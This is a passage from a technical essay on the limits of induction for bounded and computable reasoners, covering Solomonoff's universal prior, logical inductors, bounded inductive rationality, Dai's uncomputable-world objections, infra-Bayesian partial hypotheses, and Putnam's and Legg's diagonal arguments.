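The more serious objection is that the argument requires only the reasoner to be computable, but Alice, its model reasoner, is not. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) measures how far several versions of the universal prior are from being computable. It uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many alternations of "for every" and "there exists" are needed to state them. The halting problem needs only "there exists a step at which the program stops", so it is on the lowest uncomputable level. Predictions from the universal prior M are limit-computable, so a halting oracle would be enough to calculate them.

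No computable predictor can keep up with every computable method, however well it is programmed. Given any computable predictor P, we can write a program that runs P and always prints the symbol to which P assigns the lower probability. P then loses at least 1 bit on every symbol, while a method that predicts by running our program loses nothing. Shane Legg used the same idea to prove that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

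A computable reasoner therefore has to compete with a smaller class of methods. For example, it could mix only programs of up to 1,000 bits and stop each one after a million steps per prediction. This mixture is computable and never falls more than about 1,000 bits behind any program in it, since each program keeps its weight of 2^−|p|. But the reasoner would have to run more than 10^301 candidate programs before every prediction.

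### Prices on mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction describes a reasoner that is computable and also works with statements, which Alice's mixture does not. This reasoner can be uncertain about facts that calculation could in principle settle, such as what a long-running program will print. Ordinary probability theory rules out this kind of uncertainty because it requires any logical consequence of a statement to be at least as probable as the statement. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner that obeys this rule must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

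Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with a condition on a betting market. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of theorems day by day. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every statement in the language, and it has to buy and sell at those prices. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability for the statement.

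Traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. On day n, a trader can run for at most a polynomial number of steps in n, such as n² or n³. It must then output how many shares it would buy or sell at every possible set of prices, and these amounts must vary continuously with the prices.

We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every labelling of statements as true or false that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all these labellings and all days, has a fixed lower limit but no upper limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader could never have lost more than $5. By day 1,000, it holds shares worth $1,000 that cost $500, and its profit keeps growing.

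Traders can profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two statements is true, but do not prove either. A trader who buys ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each pays $5. Together, the shares are worth at least $10 under every labelling of the statements as true or false that has not been ruled out.

A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that provably runs one for any computable list of theorems. It goes through a list of all the traders, adding more each day, and gives each trader a budget to limit its losses. It combines them into one large trader, with weights that shrink by powers of two, much as the universal prior gives less weight to longer programs. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing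 under any labelling.

Such prices exist because the traders' orders have to change continuously with the price. If a trader buys a share when it is cheap and sells when it is expensive, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The large trader's daily gains are so small that their total stays below a fixed limit. If any individual trader could exploit the market, the large one could too, so none can.

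### Computations too long to run

Most of what logical inductors learn follows from one kind of argument. If the prices kept missing a pattern that a fast program could detect, a trader could use it to make unlimited profits. The prices must therefore come to reflect the pattern.

Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every starting number, its running time grows rapidly with that number, and the axioms cannot prove that it always prints one of these. Let the nth statement be that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 when it starts from n. Running the program would prove each statement, though for large n this might take far longer than n days. If the price of the nth statement on day n were below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the profit and start again. The same holds for any threshold below $1, so the price of the nth statement on day n must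 approach $1.

The reasoner thus comes to trust a generalisation about computations it has no time to run. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the prices of the three possible outputs come to add up to about $1, even while the reasoner cannot tell which output is correct. If the program tends to print 2 whenever some faster program prints 17, the prices can also reflect this.

When there is no pattern to find in a series of statements, their prices settle on the frequency with which such statements are true. One example uses the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out its value for the inputs 4 and 4 in ordinary notation. The nth statement says that the digit of π at the position given by this function for n and n is a 7. If no efficient method predicts such digits, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. Each statement's price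 eventually moves to $0 or $1 if the theorem prover settles the digit, but until then the reasoner has a sensible probability for the result of a calculation far beyond its abilities.

Logical inductors treat the halting problem in a similar way. If a fast program produces a list of programs that all halt, the inductor learns to expect them to halt, however long they take. It also learns to recognise lists of programs that provably run forever. The hardest case is a program that runs forever although the axioms cannot prove that it does, such as one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic.

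A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic eventually assigns almost no probability to C halting within any number of steps that a computable function can specify. But it never becomes certain that C runs forever, because the axioms do not rule out C halting at some point. It still avoids the mistake of the reasoner from the previous section that adopted "C halts" as an axiom and was permanently wrong about C.

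In the limit, logical inductors also recover the guarantee of the universal prior. If we add symbols to the language that stand for observations and that the axioms leave unconstrained, the prices eventually settle on probabilities that are at least a fixed fraction of the universal prior's, for every finite string of observations. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes this as universal empirical induction "given enough time to think".

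The limiting probabilities go beyond the universal prior, which cannot match them to within any fixed factor. They give positive total probability to the complete extensions of Peano arithmetic, which prove or disprove every sentence in its language. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no program can produce any of these extensions, and the universal prior gives them a total probability of zero. A computable process can therefore approach a state of belief that gives positive probability to uncomputable possibilities, although it does not reach that state on any particular day.

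### How long the guarantees take

All these results describe what happens eventually, and no program can calculate in general how long a logical inductor will take. If one could, it would give a deadline, for any statement and any margin, after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the statement is a theorem. We could then find out whether a statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price after the deadlines for smaller and smaller margins. If the statement is a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so one of the checks would eventually find the price outside the margin and rule the statement out. But no program can decide whether any given statement is a theorem of a system like Peano arithmetic, so no program can calculate these deadlines.

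The criterion also doesn't guarantee that beliefs are accurate on any particular day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still count as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime", and it can't be directed to concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The theory therefore shows that a program can have accurate beliefs about unmanageably long computations, but it doesn't provide a program that anybody could use.

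### Decisions without complete calculation

Good probabilities do not by themselves produce good decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give a similar theory for choices. They begin with an agent that can take 0.6 for certain or a bet that pays 1 if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. Standard decision theory recommends only calculating the digit and choosing accordingly. Since this is probably impossible in practice, it seems sensible to take the 0.6.

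In their theory, an agent faces a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a set of hypotheses, which could be all the programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- Over the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
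- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards on those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

A repeated version of the bet on π shows how the conditions work together. In round t, the agent can either bet on the digit at position 2^t or take a guaranteed amount x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends taking x and promises exactly x. Taking x always yields that amount, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent cannot predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis pay 1/2 on average, which is more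 than promised, so its estimates must eventually be at least about 1/2 as well.

The agent's estimates thus approach or exceed the larger of x and 1/2. Since they cannot exceed its rewards on average, it must earn that much. It can do so only by taking x when x is above 1/2 and betting on the digit when x is below 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The agent learns this policy without calculating any of the digits.

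The theory also covers situations in which the world contains a prediction of the agent. Suppose one option pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 only if the agent's own program chooses the certain option. An agent that knew all the logical facts would know its own choice and could then do better by choosing differently, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent instead learns from experience to take the certain option almost every time. The second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, while the hypothesis that recommends the certain option and predicts a reward of 1/2 is always right.

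Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can meet their conditions, but these guarantees also hold only in the limit. An agent may make bad bets on π for any finite number of rounds before it learns. They argue that no theory could give the right odds for a single bet on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agents also consider only the immediate reward, not how a choice might affect later decisions. This makes the theory less useful for dealing with a larger agent that remembers what the reasoner did and changes its behaviour in response.

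## The objection that some possible worlds get zero probability

Many people who use the universal prior treat its programs as possible worlds, although the case for the prior relies on treating them as methods of prediction. If the programs are possible worlds, a world that no program can produce has a probability of zero. Bayes' rule revises a probability by multiplying it, so no evidence can raise that probability above zero.

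*Is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005) makes this objection with a story. Aliens tell humans that some laws of physics are uncomputable and offer to sell them sealed black boxes, which they say are halting oracles. Scientists test a free sample and find nothing wrong, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. The AI reasons with the universal prior over computable worlds, so it is certain that halting oracles do not exist and attributes the sample's correct answers to chance. Dai concludes that the prior leaves out part of what we mean by induction, because enough evidence would convince people that the oracle was real.

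The probability is exactly zero. Suppose some program assigned a probability of one in a billion to the infinite list of correct answers. The probability it assigned to the first n correct answers would fall as n grew, but never below one in a billion, so it would level off. From some point on, the program would assign each correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. A second program could store the answers up to that point and then always print the likelier answer. It would print the whole list, which no program can do. Every program therefore assigns the list a probability of zero, and so does any weighted mixture of programs.

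The AI in the story could explain the box's success without luck, though. In one computable world, the box contains an enormous computer that runs each program for 10^100 steps and answers "runs forever" if the program has not stopped by then. This world takes few words to describe, and its box would pass any test that people could carry out. The AI would soon prefer this explanation to chance, and would then expect the box to keep passing tests. It would still be certain that the aliens' description was false, because it assumes that nature is computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, finds that assumption hard to evaluate.

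### Stronger priors have the same gap

Building the prior from oracle programs gives the aliens' box a positive probability. But oracle programs have their own halting problem, and a box that solved it would have probability zero. Dai points out that the same thing happens with any type of computer, because there is always a stronger one.

Dai had earlier proposed skipping the series by measuring complexity in the language of set theory. With an alphabet of n symbols, each description of length l adds n^−l to the probability of the object it describes. A halting oracle is easy to define in set theory. If the definition took 50 symbols from an alphabet of 100, the oracle would have a probability of at least 10^−100, and about 333 correct yes-or-no answers would make up for that low starting probability relative to the hypothesis that the box was guessing. But a device that could decide the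 truth of every statement of set theory could not be described in that language, so its probability would be zero. Dai did not know whether induction was impossible to formalise, the right formalism had not been found, or the intuition was wrong.

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, which Dai posted in 2012, generalises the problem using the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formal language able to express arithmetic can define its own truth. Such a definition would be a formula, True(s), that held for exactly the language's true sentences. The technique behind Gödel's theorem would then let us write a sentence L in the language that is equivalent to "True(L) does not hold". If L were true, True(L) would not hold, and if L were false, it would. Either way the formula would be wrong about L, so no such formula exists.

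Suppose a prior weights possibilities by their shortest description in this language, and an alien offers a device that it says can correctly label any sentence in the language "true" or "false". Describing what the device does would require defining truth for the language, which the language cannot do for itself, so the prior gives the device zero probability. A person would give the alien's claim some small chance of being true. A richer language could describe this device, but not a device that does the same for the richer language's own sentences.

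One reply in the discussion was that such a device is inconceivable, so zero is the right probability. If we ask the device whether it will answer "no" to this very question, neither answer can be correct, so no consistent world contains a device that answers every question about that world. Dai answered that his device only decides sentences of a particular formal language, which may be too limited to describe the world containing the device. This seems right. A halting oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs without contradiction, because a machine that contains the oracle is not an ordinary program. The inconceivability argument works only against devices that must also answer questions about themselves.

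### A number that every prior neglects

Dai's other argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". The phrase has 57 letters, so it seems to define a number that, by description, cannot be defined in under sixty letters.

Let P be any probability distribution over the positive integers, and let N be 3↑↑↑3, a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most N integers can have a probability of 1/N or more. The rest have less, and we can call the smallest of them x. If this description of x, including the definition of P, took 1,000 bits, a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a probability of around 2^−1,000. But P gives x less than 1/N, which is vastly smaller. So P does not favour everything that has a short description, and the same argument applies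 to any replacement for P.

Commenters objected that the definition of P might be long. The definition would need roughly log₂ N bits to escape the argument, and that number is a tower of threes with trillions of levels. A better objection is that nobody can calculate x from its description, so a prior based on programs gives no reason to favour it. Dai responded by asking how we could be so sure that uncomputable physics wouldn't let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us. The argument then depends on the same intuition as the alien box.

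Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, had already given a version that assumes nothing about short descriptions. For each n, there is a smallest integer to which P gives a probability below 1/(3↑↑↑n). A new distribution, P′, gives this integer a probability of 1/3^n and shares out what is left in proportion to P. For n = 2, P′ gives the integer a probability of 1/9, while P gives it less than one in 7.6 trillion. The ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit as n increases, so P does not stay within any fixed factor of P′.

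The universal prior is attractive because it stays within a fixed factor of every computable predictor. Dai's construction proves that no definable prior can stay within a fixed factor of every definable prior. It uses a diagonal argument, like the proof that no computable predictor can match every computable method. The objection therefore applies equally to every formal theory of induction and gives no reason to prefer another one to Solomonoff's.

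### A thousand bits of Chaitin's constant

In a variant of the story, the aliens sell a sheet of paper listing what they say are the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's constant. People quickly check the first few digits by working out which short programs halt, and they check a few more over the following generations.

Suppose a buyer starts with odds of 2^−20, about one to a million, that the sheet is genuine rather than a record of coin flips. Coin flips would match each checked digit with probability 1/2, so every match doubles the odds. After thirty matches the odds are 2^−20 × 2^30 = 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the sheet. The buyer should then be about 99.95% confident that the next digit will match. The matches rule out only coin flips, because a forger who had calculated the first forty digits and invented the rest would have passed the same checks.

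The objection is that a reasoner with the universal prior could never become so confident. The digits of Chaitin's constant look random to every program, so the reasoner would keep giving each new digit a probability of about 50%. But the reasoner has already seen the thousand digits on the sheet, and the digits that people check later repeat them. A program can therefore copy them from the sheet, as in the example of the two orbs.

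This program and one that treats the later digits as random both assign the sheet itself a probability of 2^−1,000. If the copying rule makes the first program 20 bits longer, that program starts with odds of 2^−20 against the second, and after thirty matches the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour, the same as the buyer's. A rule that took 200 bits would need 210 matches to reach the same odds, perhaps more than people could ever check. However, a reasoner that had already seen many documents turn out to be accurate would need fewer extra bits.

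The full mixture contains many other programs, but they can do little harm. The prior cannot beat coin flipping on Chaitin's constant by more than a fixed number of bits, so it must lose nearly 1,000 bits on the sheet. The dominance guarantee limits its total loss to 1,000 bits plus the length of the copying program, which leaves only a limited loss for the later digits.

### Learning to rely on the box

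The box is a harder case because its answers are uncomputable but far from random. A million of them contain only about 20 bits of information. A program that treats the answers as coin flips and then relies on them would lose a million bits on the answers alone. The universal prior loses far fewer bits on them, so the dominance guarantee would still hold even if the prior did very badly at predicting the results when people later check the answers.

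A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* described the rule that the prior would need to learn. Whenever the box answers that a program runs forever, the rule predicts that nobody will ever see the program stop. Otherwise, it gives the program a small chance of stopping at each step. This rule is computable even if the box's answers are not.

For several years, no one knew whether the universal prior learns such rules. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) gave the example of a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before and the other bits can be anything. They observed that any child would soon learn to predict the repeated bits. They then proved that the prior's probability for the correct bit approaches 1 wherever a computable rule fixes that bit, whatever the rest of the sequence is.

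The result depends on rescaling the prior's probabilities, a detail that rarely matters. Some programs print part of the sequence and then stop or get stuck, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 as the next bit add up to less than 1. Lattimore and colleagues rescale them to add up to 1. Without this step, on some sequences the prior never fully learns even the repetition rule.

Their proof also relied on an unpublished result by other mathematicians, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public version of it. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* reaches the same conclusion by another method and also measures how fast the prior's predictions improve. The error on a bit is the probability that the prior gives to the wrong value. If a program of k bits generates the entire sequence, the errors add up to at most about 0.69k. If a program fixes only some of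 the bits, the sum of the errors on those bits can grow without limit, though very slowly. The sum of their squares is still finite, so the error can exceed 10%, for example, only a finite number of times.

The limit could be very large, because the bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove grows exponentially with the length of the program. The bound grows much more slowly, as a power of the length, if the rule computes each answer from the question just before it within a fixed time limit. The universal prior therefore learns to rely on the box, but these results do not show that it learns as quickly as a person would.

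### Whether equal predictions are enough

In the 2009 exchange with Dai, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the universal prior as a method of prediction, not a claim that the universe is computable. Dai agreed that a computable person could not beat the prior at prediction, so he looked for bets where a person would win more.

One of his games uses a sequence of BB(1) ones followed by a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on, where BB is the Busy Beaver function. In each round, a player either takes a guaranteed payment of 2^−100 or bets that the next symbol is a zero, which pays 1 if correct. After the first few runs, each run of ones is so long that a person does best by always taking the guaranteed payment.

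A player who uses the universal prior will sometimes bet on a zero. In a round that is easy to describe, such as one exactly twice as far along as the last zero, some short program predicts a zero, which can raise the probability of a zero above 2^−100. Dai argues that the player loses infinitely many of these bets and so falls behind the person without limit. This is consistent with the dominance guarantee, because assigning probability 2^−90 to a zero when the next symbol is a one adds almost nothing to the logarithmic loss.

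The online post *does solomonoff always win* describes a simpler game in which players guess each term of a sequence of 0s and 1s, and each term is the opposite of the universal prior's guess. The prior's logarithmic loss is hardly worse than a coin flipper's, but all its guesses are wrong, while at any stage either "always 0" or "always 1" has been right at least half the time.

Yudkowsky replied that good predictions should usually lead to good decisions unless the environment is a more intelligent adversary. The post's author answered that we would need a prior over uncomputable worlds to call such environments rare, and Dai's version of Berry's paradox suggests that no such prior is satisfactory. Equal predictive success therefore does not guarantee equal winnings, although the known exceptions are sequences that somebody designed for the purpose.

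Another reply is that only testable differences matter. *RE* (Goertzel 2005), an email sent twenty minutes after Dai's, argued that a finite mind should give "uncomputable" and "uncomputable with my resources" the same probability because it has no evidence that could distinguish them. This can't be quite right, because a box that runs each program for 10^100 steps is computable, but no person could reproduce its answers. If such a box has any chance of existing, "uncomputable with my resources" must be more probable than "uncomputable". But Goertzel is right that no finite set of tests can separate the two.

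In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson describes an "algorithmic Bayesian" who goes further and holds that whatever the universal prior cannot predict about a physical system is random in any meaningful sense. One response is that the prior can also fail to predict a sequence that follows a definite rule, if the rule is uncomputable. As with Alice and Bob, the two sides then disagree about what the sequence is, but neither can predict it better than the other.

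The same disagreement remains about the box. Suppose its output is that the program searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture runs forever. Someone who believes the box is a halting oracle will conclude that the conjecture is true. A reasoner who has learned to rely on the box will predict that nobody ever finds a counterexample. No observation could favour one conclusion over the other, but they differ because the conjecture also covers even numbers that nobody will ever check.

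The universal prior can give a high probability to the claim that no check will ever contradict the box, since the program that relies on the box predicts this, but it still gives zero probability to the claim that the box's infinite list of answers is correct. The prior weights programs only by how short they are and how well they predict. One of them could contain a formal theory of oracles and derive its predictions from the theorems, and we might say that the belief is inside that program. But a shorter program with the same predictions would have more weight, even if nothing in it corresponded to the idea of an oracle.

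Predicting as if the box were an oracle is therefore different from believing that it is. Dai's objection shows that a mixture of computable worlds cannot represent this belief, even though people can hold it and it is true in his story. The mixture may still predict the box just as well in the long run, since the objection does not rule that out.

### Hypotheses that leave most of the world open

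A reasoner could represent such beliefs more directly if its hypotheses did not have to describe entire worlds. A partial hypothesis constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. An example is "Whenever the box answers that a program runs forever, nobody will see it stop." This short hypothesis can be true in an uncomputable world.

Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) develops a theory of prediction with hypotheses of this kind. Consider a sequence of bits, numbered from zero, in which the even-numbered bits follow no computable rule and each odd-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The even-numbered bits could be the binary digits of Chaitin's constant. No complete computable hypothesis predicts every bit correctly, but the repetition is easy to describe.

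Kosoy represents a partial hypothesis as a set of probability distributions over complete sequences. The repetition hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every odd-numbered bit is certain to equal the bit before it. The set includes a distribution in which the even-numbered bits are fair coin flips, one in which they are all zeros, and one in which they are the digits of Chaitin's constant. The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of its members is also a member. The hypothesis is true if the distribution that generates the data is in the set.

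Several partial hypotheses can therefore be true at once. For example, a reasoner can accept both that odd-numbered bits repeat and that every hundredth bit is a zero. Complete hypotheses, by contrast, share a total probability of 1.

Kosoy proves that for any countable list of partial hypotheses (one we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on), some forecaster learns every true hypothesis on the list. With probability 1, its forecasts get arbitrarily close to agreeing with each true hypothesis. This holds even if an adversary chooses the distribution from within the set and reacts to the forecasts. In the example, the forecaster's probability that the next odd-numbered bit will repeat the one before it approaches 1. The same is true for the odd-numbered bit a thousand places later, or at any other fixed distance. The theorem guarantees nothing about the even-numbered bits.

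The proof uses a betting market similar to the one in logical induction. Each hypothesis has its own gamblers, whose bets make money if it is true. Kosoy shows that prices exist at which no gambler can win without limit, so the forecasts must move towards every true hypothesis.

This guarantee still does not provide certainty about the whole future. A forecaster could give each coming repetition a probability of 99.9%, raise that figure as it learned, and always give zero probability to the claim that the repetition will continue forever. But the general claim is now one of the reasoner's hypotheses, and the reasoner can hold it without choosing between complete worlds.

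### Acting on the worst case

A reasoner that leaves part of the world unspecified also needs a way to make decisions, because a partial hypothesis may not determine the expected reward of an action. Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in August 2020. In this theory, the value of an action is its lowest expected reward under any distribution the hypothesis allows, and the reasoner should choose the action with the highest value. Later work such as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to agents that learn from rewards.

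According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the philosopher Isaac Levi had earlier called such sets of distributions credal sets, and the rule of maximising the worst case follows from natural axioms about preferences.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) studied how fast an agent can learn to act in this way. They argue that an exact description of the physical world would be far too complex for any agent inside it, so the agent should look for constraints that the world satisfies. One of their examples is a robot that does household tasks. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles, but people may react to it in ways it cannot predict.

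In their model, an agent chooses an action in each of T rounds, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a a convex set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. If M is true, nature can choose any distribution from the set in each round, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The value of M is the reward that the best action guarantees,

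V(M) = max over a of min over μ in M(a) of the expected reward under μ.

The agent's regret is T × V(M) minus its expected total reward in the worst case that M allows. Suppose M guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 to an agent that acts on the box's answers, and guarantees no more than that to an agent that acts differently. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent's regret is 7,000 minus its worst-case expected total reward.

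Appel and Kosoy prove that in several settings regret grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. In one of them, the agent plays T episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions, and the bound is about H√(S³AT). The previous bound grew with T^(2/3). Halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes under the new bound, compared with eight times as many under the old one. If several hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret on all of them earns at least about as much per round as the most favourable one guarantees.

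The standard is modest, however. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* notes that matching the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight. A hypothesis that leaves many outcomes open may also guarantee little value. Under the repetition hypothesis, a bet that pays 1 if the next even-numbered bit is a one has a worst-case value of zero, so an agent that relied on this hypothesis alone would prefer a guaranteed cent.

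Dai's argument also applies to partial hypotheses to some extent, because any countable list leaves some of them out and the guarantees apply only to true hypotheses on the list. But the list needs to include only one useful constraint that the world satisfies, which is a much weaker requirement than including a complete description of the world.

A bounded reasoner may still be unable to use these methods. Kosoy proves that a suitable forecaster exists, but does not consider how much computation it needs. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in the episodic setting. A partial hypothesis can be much smaller than the world it describes, but finding a true and useful one may still take more computation than the reasoner has.

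## What a small predictor cannot learn or prove

A bounded reasoner would face proven limits even if every system in the world were computable. The best-known limit on prediction comes from Putnam's 1963 criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a number that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam's *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic* (1979), which reprints that criticism, argues that no such definition can do as well as a reasonably good judge of evidence does without one.

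Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* sets out two conditions for a universal learning method. If the observations follow any computable pattern, the method must, from some point on, always give the correct next observation a probability above 50%. The method must also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions.

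### A sequence that contradicts every forecast

Putnam's proof relies on the predictor's diagonal sequence, the computable sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts.

Take a predictor that goes by majority vote. It forecasts whichever symbol has appeared more often so far, or 0 if the two are level. The first five steps are:

| Step | Symbols so far | Forecast | Next symbol |
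|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence alternates forever because it always has either as many ones as zeros or one more. The pattern is easy to continue, but majority vote predicts every symbol wrong.

A predictor that always expects the symbol to change would learn this sequence at once. But if its first forecast is 0, its own diagonal sequence is 1111…, since it keeps forecasting a change to 0 and the program keeps printing 1. Majority vote makes one mistake on that sequence and then predicts it correctly. Each predictor can therefore learn the sequence on which the other always fails. We could combine them into a predictor that learns both sequences, but the combined predictor would always fail on its own diagonal sequence.

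This matters for anyone who wants to replace the universal prior with a computable approximation. Versions of the prior based on different programming languages almost surely come to agree as the data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that two computable approximations may not, because each gives zero probability to its own diagonal sequence and may give positive probability to the other's. Nielsen and Stewart proved that if one predictor gives positive probability to something another rules out, it must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

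Limit-computable predictions don't avoid the problem either. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who uses them has to decide in each round when to stop refining the estimate and act on it. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and has a diagonal sequence. If no program could make it, a computable agent can't follow the procedure. Giving every predictor a halting oracle doesn't remove the problem, because the same proof works for programs with that oracle.

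Putnam believed that scientists avoid the difficulty by relying on theories that people actually propose. In his preferred method, people add hypotheses to a list over time, and the scientist predicts with the first one that fits all the data so far. If the true hypothesis ever joins the list, the method eventually adopts it and keeps it. Sterkenburg replies that this method has the same problem as Carnap's. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the method has a diagonal sequence, and the program never proposes the correct hypothesis about that sequence. People would do better only if they could generate hypotheses in a way that no program could.

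### How large a predictor has to be

Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequence, but not what a predictor of a given size can learn. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, answers this question for predictors with unlimited time, memory and data. His predictors are programs that read the symbols so far and always finish with a guess of 0 or 1 for the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if its guesses are all correct from some point on. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity.

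A program for a predictor's diagonal sequence needs only the predictor and a short routine that reverses its guesses. If the routine takes 100 bits, a predictor with a complexity of 10,000 bits has a diagonal sequence with a complexity of at most 10,100. Now suppose some predictor p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It doesn't learn its diagonal sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must be greater than n. Hence

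K(p) > n − c,

where K(p) is the predictor's complexity and c is the length of the reversing routine. With c = 100, a predictor that learns every sequence up to a million bits must have a complexity of more than 999,900 bits.

This bound is almost exact. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever, and build h into a predictor. Before guessing symbol k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols. It then copies symbol k + 1 from one whose first k symbols match the data. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever get that far, and any that print a different sequence eventually fail to match the data. Writing down h takes about n + 1 bits. For n = 1,000,000, the predictor needs about 41 bits more than a million, plus a fixed amount of code.

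Legg's argument is more worrying for a bounded reasoner when complexity includes computing time. Reversing a guess takes almost no time, so if a predictor spends a second on each guess, a program on a computer of the same speed can run the predictor and print the opposite symbol in barely more than a second, producing a sequence on which the predictor fails. A system can therefore be unpredictable to a reasoner that is only slightly smaller and faster. Random guessing helps only a little, because a program can print whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, and the predictor is then right no more than about half the time.

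### Complex sequences that are easy to learn

Some sequences are far more complex than a predictor that can learn them. Suppose a sequence starts with a million coin flips and continues with zeros forever. Its complexity is almost certainly close to a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million symbols. A short program that looks for repetition can also learn a sequence that repeats the same million coin flips forever. It doesn't have to contain the flips, because it can read them from the data.

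A sequence is therefore hard to learn because predicting it requires information that the predictor can't get by observing it, not because its complexity is high. Legg proves that for any n, there is such a sequence, with a complexity of about n bits, that no predictor shorter than about n bits can learn.

The construction combines all the predictors shorter than n bits into a single predictor that always follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far, then takes the diagonal sequence of that combined predictor. At every step the current leader makes a mistake, so the lowest number of mistakes in the group rises without limit. Every member therefore makes infinitely many mistakes. The combined predictor's program has to include the number of short programs that are genuine predictors, which takes up to n bits to write down, so the complexity of the sequence is only slightly more than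 n.

These sequences must also take extremely long to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol within 2^n steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next symbol. The result still holds if we replace 2^n with 2^(2^n), or with a computable function that grows even faster.

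A small predictor with unlimited time can learn any sequence that a computer could print at a practical speed. This is little help to a reasoner with limited time, because guessing the 101st symbol this way could take about 2^202 steps, or more than 10^60. Such a reasoner still cannot learn the diagonal sequence that takes barely more than a second per symbol to compute.

### Predictors whose power nobody can prove

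Legg shows that there is a limit to how powerful we can prove a predictor to be. For each formal system with only true theorems, there is a number m such that, for any n above m, the system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. He estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

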